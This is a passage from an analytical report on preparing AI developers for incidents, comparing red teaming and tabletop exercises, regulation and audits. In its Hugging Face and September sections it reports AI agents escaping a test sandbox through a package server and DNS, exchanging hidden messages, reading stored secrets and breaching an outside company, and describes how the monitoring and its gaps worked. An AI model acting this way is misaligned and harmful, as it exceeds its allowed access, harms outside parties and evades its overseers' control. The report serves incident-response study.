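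The appendix to the 2025 framework also suggests some ways of testing people. These include measuring how quickly staff close a known way around the safeguards and how well human monitoring teams meet their time limits. It also suggests studying whether the people who receive an alert understand it and act before significant harm occurs. Such a study would test much of what a drill tests. But OpenAI calls these suggestions illustrative, so it has not committed to carrying out any of them.

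Red teaming of safeguards also leaves out the decisions of senior managers, which were part of the original reason for the drills. For example, staff took two and a half hours to stop the training run of 20 September, even though the monitoring had worked. They had no agreed default for what to do if the automatic stop failed. The 2023 drills were supposed to produce such defaults, but a drill might not have prevented the delay, since it might have covered a different scenario.

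Staff could easily drill the August rule on when to pause flagged activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to check it. Even if everybody meets these targets, a model could continue for an hour. Staff could use a drill to test whether an hour is realistic at night, and a tabletop exercise to discuss whether it is short enough.

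Anthropic has made a commitment closer to the sequence described here. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to prepare procedures for pausing training, for security incidents involving a model's weights, and for serious weaknesses in a released model, and to run exercises to check that it was ready. Its response to such a weakness could include restricting access to the model, as the coding agent's developer planned to do. However, the policy did not require the scenarios to come from red-team findings. That version is also two years old, and a company can drop such a promise in a revision, as OpenAI did.

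### Rehearsing the political reaction

On 9 October 2026, Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what might follow a disaster caused by AI. They think the most likely disaster is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, electricity or water. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* says the scenarios include a swarm of AI agents escaping from a company's test environment, and an attacker finding a new way to misuse an already available model.

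OpenAI confirmed part of this. A spokesperson said the company runs preparedness exercises in which "teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. That fits the definition of a tabletop exercise and is the clearest public evidence that OpenAI still holds exercises after giving its drills a lower priority. But the spokesperson did not say who takes part, how often the exercises happen, or whether the results have ever changed a release. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a reprint of the Axios report.

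The planning Axios describes is mainly about politics. The planners assume that Democrats would move quickly against AI after a disaster, and that Congress might lack the expertise to respond well. The companies don't expect regulation to pass now, but they want to influence the laws politicians turn to after a disaster, so much of the effort goes into educating members of Congress. Axios also says the planning involves "red-teaming for worst-case scenarios", which seems to mean challenging assumptions rather than attacking a model.

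In the political exercise, the harm has already happened, and the executives discuss how voters and legislators will react. An exercise about a release starts earlier. The coding agent's managers had to decide what to do while keys might still be leaking, and they could still postpone the release. They left with a list of people who could cut the agent's internet access. A company might prepare thoroughly for hearings in Congress without finding out that nobody on the night shift has permission to stop its product.

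The two kinds of exercise could share a scenario. If it begins with agents escaping from a test environment, the facilitator can spend the first hour on who stops them and turn to Congress later. This opening would also make it easy to use real findings, because OpenAI's agents have already escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

Press officers and lawyers would also benefit from some of the political planning. The Axios report mentions a campaign against South Korean financial organisations. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, a hacker used several AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker allegedly used Chinese models for the theft and asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell the data. A developer whose model played only a small part in a crime may still be asked about the whole crime before the developer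 has read its own logs.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, which includes red teaming, and to report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks and respond to critical safety incidents.

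| Rule | Is it binding? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | The Act is binding; the code is voluntary | Adversarial testing and reports of serious incidents; the code generally expects outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Yes | A published framework; disclosure of how far outside evaluators took part; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
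| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours |

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian law and the EU code, and the document does not mention tabletop exercises, which suggests that neither requires them. This evidence is indirect, and the document is a public summary of a longer framework, but a company that held exercises to satisfy a regulator would have little reason to leave them out.

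European banks, by contrast, must hold a joint exercise after a mandatory test and then write a plan to fix the weaknesses that the testers found, even if they have followed every rule. OpenAI also promises a remediation plan, but for cases where it finds that it has departed from the EU code.

The AI rules also mainly cover very large harms. The coding agent's leaked keys and the sexualised pictures from Copilot Designer would probably fall well below the level of harm OpenAI's framework covers. A developer that ran tabletop exercises only for incidents these laws cover would never rehearse the failures its red team finds most often.

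A facilitator can still use the reporting deadlines. If the scenario is serious enough for the law to apply, she can ask the lawyer when the reporting period began and who may send the report. In New York, a company that takes a day to agree that an incident has happened could argue that the 72 hours did not start until then, and it would be better to settle that question before release.

### Voluntary promises and the dispute over audits

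The federal government has so far relied on cooperation. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) describes a White House arrangement under which developers can give the government up to 30 days of early access to a new model. That would leave time for the government to red team the model and for both sides to spend an afternoon discussing the findings, if they wanted to.

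On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could ask to see after-action reports and check whether the company had made the corrections. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could refuse without breaking the law.

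Some state legislators want to make outside audits compulsory. Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat such proposals in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI responds that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for telling the public about serious AI incidents. In September 2026 it had no such policy, and its response plan dealt with reports to the authorities. Participants in a tabletop exercise that month could therefore have had to decide what to tell the public without a policy to follow.

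Another proposal would require advanced AI systems to have a kill switch. It has support from both parties and from some of the industry, although NDTV notes that experts doubt whether anyone could shut down all AI systems. A rule for individual products would be more practical, but it would also need to require drills. The coding agent's developer could have satisfied a law that required only a switch, since its two managers had the power to cut internet access, but cutting it at night would still have taken them three hours.

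## What evidence is there that it works?

No published study appears to have compared red teaming followed by a tabletop exercise with either step alone, in AI or any other field. European regulators require banks to do something similar, but the requirement isn't evidence that it helps. The available evidence concerns parts of the process. Health services have studied exercises for decades, and several well-documented failures show what happens when people receive a warning and don't act on it.

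### The missing study

To test the full sequence directly, researchers could randomly assign product teams to receive a red team's written report, do a tabletop exercise on an invented scenario, or go through the full sequence. All the teams would spend the same number of hours, so that extra time couldn't explain any advantage of the full sequence. A few months later, an evaluator who didn't know which preparation a team had received would stage a failure without warning and record how long the team took to notice it, find somebody with the authority to act, and contain it. Half of the staged failures should be ones that no red team had reported, to show whether the preparation carries over to new problems. The researchers would also count how many of the agreed corrections each team had made.

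A trial of red teaming followed by a tabletop exercise would be hard to run because it would need many teams. Suppose 50 percent of the teams that only read a report contain the failure in time, and 70 percent of those that complete the full sequence do. The trial would need about 93 teams in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, and no AI developer releases that many comparable products. Recording how many minutes each team takes, instead of whether it succeeds, would reduce the number needed. If the sequence shortened the average response by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the teams' times vary), about 17 teams in each group would be enough, which several companies could manage together.

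### What health exercises improve

*Effectiveness of hospital staff mass-casualty incident training methods* (Hsu, Jenckes and colleagues, 2004) reviews 21 studies of disaster training for hospital staff. Seventeen dealt with drills, four with computer simulations and other technology, and none with tabletop exercises. The drills seemed to familiarise staff with procedures and to expose problems in communication and patient flow, but most of the studies had serious design weaknesses.

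A later review, *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017), covered about 60 papers on several types of exercise, including tabletops. Participants commonly reported that they knew more and felt better prepared, and the exercises often revealed gaps in plans. There was much less evidence on whether anyone performed better in a real emergency.

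Participants' confidence is a poor measure of whether an exercise worked, and it may even be misleading. The coding agent's managers left their exercise less sure that they could contain a leak, and their doubts were justified. Their answers to a questionnaire about whether they felt better prepared might have made the exercise look like a failure.

Maternity wards offer better measurements, because emergencies there are common enough to count. *Does training in obstetric emergencies improve neonatal outcome?* (Draycott, Sibanda and colleagues, 2006) compared more than 19,000 births from before and after staff at Southmead Hospital in Bristol began attending training days that included practical drills. The rate of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth fell from about 87 to 45 per 10,000, and the rate of brain injury from lack of oxygen fell from about 27 to 14 per 10,000. But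 the study had no control group, so other changes at the hospital could explain part of the improvement. *Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland* (Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which 12 maternity units introduced similar training in a random order. It found no clear reduction in the number of babies in poor condition.

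The evidence is stronger for written plans, which a tabletop exercise is supposed to produce. *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga, Bader and colleagues, 2013) put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its emergencies and worked from memory in the rest. The teams missed 6 percent of the essential steps with a checklist and 23 percent without one. This result supports giving the on-call engineer a short list of actions for an emergency. However, doctors already had good evidence for the steps on those checklists, while nobody has tested whether the coding agent's contingencies are the right ones.

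### Warnings that changed little

The best-known case of ignored findings is the US aviation red team that Zenko describes. Bogdan Dzakovic, who had led tests for the team, complained to the US Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower disclosures. In 2003 the office reported that the Federal Aviation Administration had grossly mismanaged the team and so endangered the public. The case is good evidence that accurate findings can achieve nothing when leaders don't act on them, but weaker evidence that acting on them would have prevented the September 11 attacks. The 9/11 Commission noted that the rules then allowed passengers to carry short knives, so better screening for bombs and guns might not have stopped the hijackers.

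In October 2016, about 950 people from British government bodies and health services spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, which began in the seventh week of an imaginary influenza pandemic. Public Health England concluded the following year that the country's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons. According to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the government had completed only eight of them by June 2020. The National Audit Office found in 2021 that officials had postponed some pandemic work so they could prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

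Cygnus shows that an exercise can reveal a real weakness more than three years before it matters, and that people can then put other work ahead of fixing it. It can't show how many lives would have been saved by completing the remaining lessons. The inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans were mainly about influenza and included little on stopping a virus from spreading. Completing all 22 lessons would have left part of that problem unsolved.

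The American exercise series Crimson Contagion ran from January to August 2019 and involved 12 states and 19 federal departments and agencies. In its scenario, an influenza virus from China made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. A draft report from that October described confusion about which federal agency was in charge and shortages of money and medical supplies. All of these problems recurred in 2020. But the first Covid-19 cases appeared in China about two months after the draft, and no government could have built mask factories in that time, though it might have settled which agency was in charge. The case is therefore better evidence that exercises can predict problems than that officials neglected the findings.

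People remember all three cases because a disaster followed. People rarely write books about exercises that warned of disasters that never happened, so these cases can't show how often a warning is right. Accounts of successes are selective in the same way. Zenko's examples of success include a tabletop exercise that the New York police held after the Mumbai terrorist attacks, but a good exercise doesn't show what would have happened without it.

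### Hugging Face: alerts and decisions

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 produced the most detailed public record of how an AI developer responded to its own models' misbehaviour. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off. The agents worked in sealed environments but could install software packages from an internal server running a program called Artifactory. They used that server to leave each other messages and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. The times below come from OpenAI's technical report.

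| Time in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server. Around this time, an internal team notices agents exchanging messages and getting internet access that they should not have. |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights on the server. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
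| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy use makes the server crash. Responders discover the administrator rights and take the server offline. |
| 7 July | Cyber-security tests resume with a rebuilt server. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. |
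| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack and informs the company. |

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, the on-call staff let the test run. The responders already knew that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, and someone had to decide whether this was a strange test result or an emergency. An internal team had seen agents using a message board in May, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand why it mattered, and the team's finding in effect had no way to reach the people making the decision.

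In early July, OpenAI sensibly removed the credentials that the agents had shared, blocked the vulnerable routes and rebuilt the server. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed on 6 July. The agents then found another flaw and were back on the internet within a day or so of the tests resuming. Like the coding agent's 3,000 clean trials, the three failed attempts were weak evidence about attacks that nobody had tried.

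The agents were also much faster than the people responding to them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, found that within hours of the first message on the main message board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages between them.

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Someone writing a tabletop exercise might have left out that inquiry because it seemed too contrived.

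The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took full control of one of the machines running the package server. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version. A shutdown drill should therefore include an independent check that nothing is still running.

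Most of this account depends on OpenAI's word. METR confirmed much of what the agents did, but its review did not cover OpenAI's investigation or planned repairs, and it did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Outsiders have therefore not established who received the June alert or why they advised against stopping. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several of them.

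The incident shows that detecting and repairing a problem is not always enough. It can't show that a tabletop exercise would have changed the outcome. On 27 June the staff had many of the facts and judged that the test could continue, and they might have made the same judgement in an exercise. The best argument for an exercise is that it would have put the question to more senior people, with time to think, before anything had gone wrong. Consistent with this argument, OpenAI plans to respond to the incident by setting triggers for escalating a problem, naming the teams that must respond, and clarifying who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

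### The replay and the September escape

In October, OpenAI ran the recorded activity from July past its new monitoring system. In this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The monitors for misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developer did not intend) had not been running in the original tests. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) points out that the replay is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check.

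It is unclear which escape OpenAI counted from. The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on 11 July, so an alert about 30 hours earlier would have come late on 9 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents had first reached the internet almost two days before that. On the morning of 9 July, they had also run commands in an application that a customer hosted on Modal, a cloud service. OpenAI believes the warning would have let staff intervene "well before our models were able to access external services", as quoted by The Tribune. That may be true of Hugging Face but not of the Modal customer, unless the alert came much more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach.

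A replay also tests a known case. The engineers who improved the monitoring knew what the agents had done in July, so the system ought to recognise it. Recorded agents can't change their behaviour in response to the monitors, and a replay can't test whether anyone would act on an alert. An alert 30 hours before the break-in would have been useful only if someone had acted on it, and the break-in happened despite a much earlier alert on 27 June.

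The escape on 20 September was a better test than the replay, because it was new and the people responding did not know how it would end. The model got out through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, rather than through the package server. The monitoring detected the escape, so it worked on at least one route that the replay did not cover. However, staff were slow to stop the run after the automatic stop failed.

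| | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From escape to alert | 11 days, from reaching the internet on 8 July | 15 minutes |
| From alert to action | 5 hours 34 minutes until staff began stopping the tests | 3 minutes until a person began reviewing the alert; about two and a half hours until the run stopped |
| What OpenAI paused | Some training, for two weeks | Training of its most advanced models, for 11 days |

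Between the two incidents, OpenAI improved greatly at detection but much less at deciding to stop. This is only one comparison, and the incidents differed in severity, but a tabletop exercise can expose the kind of delay that occurred in September.

OpenAI has taken some steps to look for failures it hasn't seen before. According to Diario TI, its monitoring starts with automatic classifiers that are cheap to run, and a random 5 percent of the traffic they label harmless still gets a more thorough check. РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safety systems and found several weaknesses. Those weaknesses would make better exercise scenarios than another replay of July's events.

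### Objections to the sequence

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that the exercise only makes executives look responsible and gives the company something to mention to a regulator, without changing anything. Cygnus suggests that even an honest exercise with a blunt report can fail to bring about change. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) similarly worries that companies will announce plans they are unlikely to follow. He proposes that AI developers, cloud companies and government agencies file plans with a public authority for how they would respond to specified scenarios. A company could also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when a trigger it had set for itself was met.

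No such registry exists, and developers have little reason to volunteer for one. An easier check is to ask what the exercise changed. The coding agent's developer could point to a new switch, a named owner and a drill with a recorded time. The sceptic is probably right about any company that can't name a permission, deadline or release decision that changed after an exercise.

There is better evidence for the worry about false assurance, since exercises raise participants' confidence more reliably than they improve measured results. A developer might release a riskier product because the exercise made everyone feel ready, in which case it would have been safer to skip the exercise. The rule that an untested plan cannot lower the risk estimate addresses this problem, but only if the executive follows it when the release date is close. A written limit on acceptable risk makes that easier.

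Any method that starts from known findings risks preparing people for the last failure. Britain planned for influenza and then faced a coronavirus, and OpenAI's agents used a package server in July and DNS in September. Memorising the July attack would have taught a team little about the September one. But in both attacks someone had to decide, with incomplete information, whether to stop a valuable run. A facilitator should therefore spend most of the exercise on who may act and on what evidence, and little on the technical details of the attack. Mengesha recommends testing a plan against many possible futures instead of one forecast. A developer can do this on a small scale by running the same contingencies through an invented failure as well as a real one.

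Tabletop exercises also take time that engineers could spend repairing other flaws. A four-hour exercise with a dozen people takes 48 working hours, more than an engineer's week, and the preparation may take several times as long. This objection is sound when the developer knows of a serious failure that it hasn't repaired, because no discussion makes up for leaving it open. It is also sound for a small team with a low-risk product, because the team can decide in ten minutes who would switch the product off.

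The events of early July are evidence against relying on fixes alone for a powerful agent. OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about, and the agents found another almost at once. Mengesha accepts that prevention still deserves most of the effort where the harm could be extreme, but argues that an additional hour may do more good if people spend it preparing to respond. He argues by analogy with nuclear safety and pandemic planning and has no measurements from AI companies, so how to divide the time is still a matter of judgement. When red teaming keeps finding new ways past the repairs, as it would have with that server, spending an afternoon working out who can stop the system is probably more useful than making one more repair.
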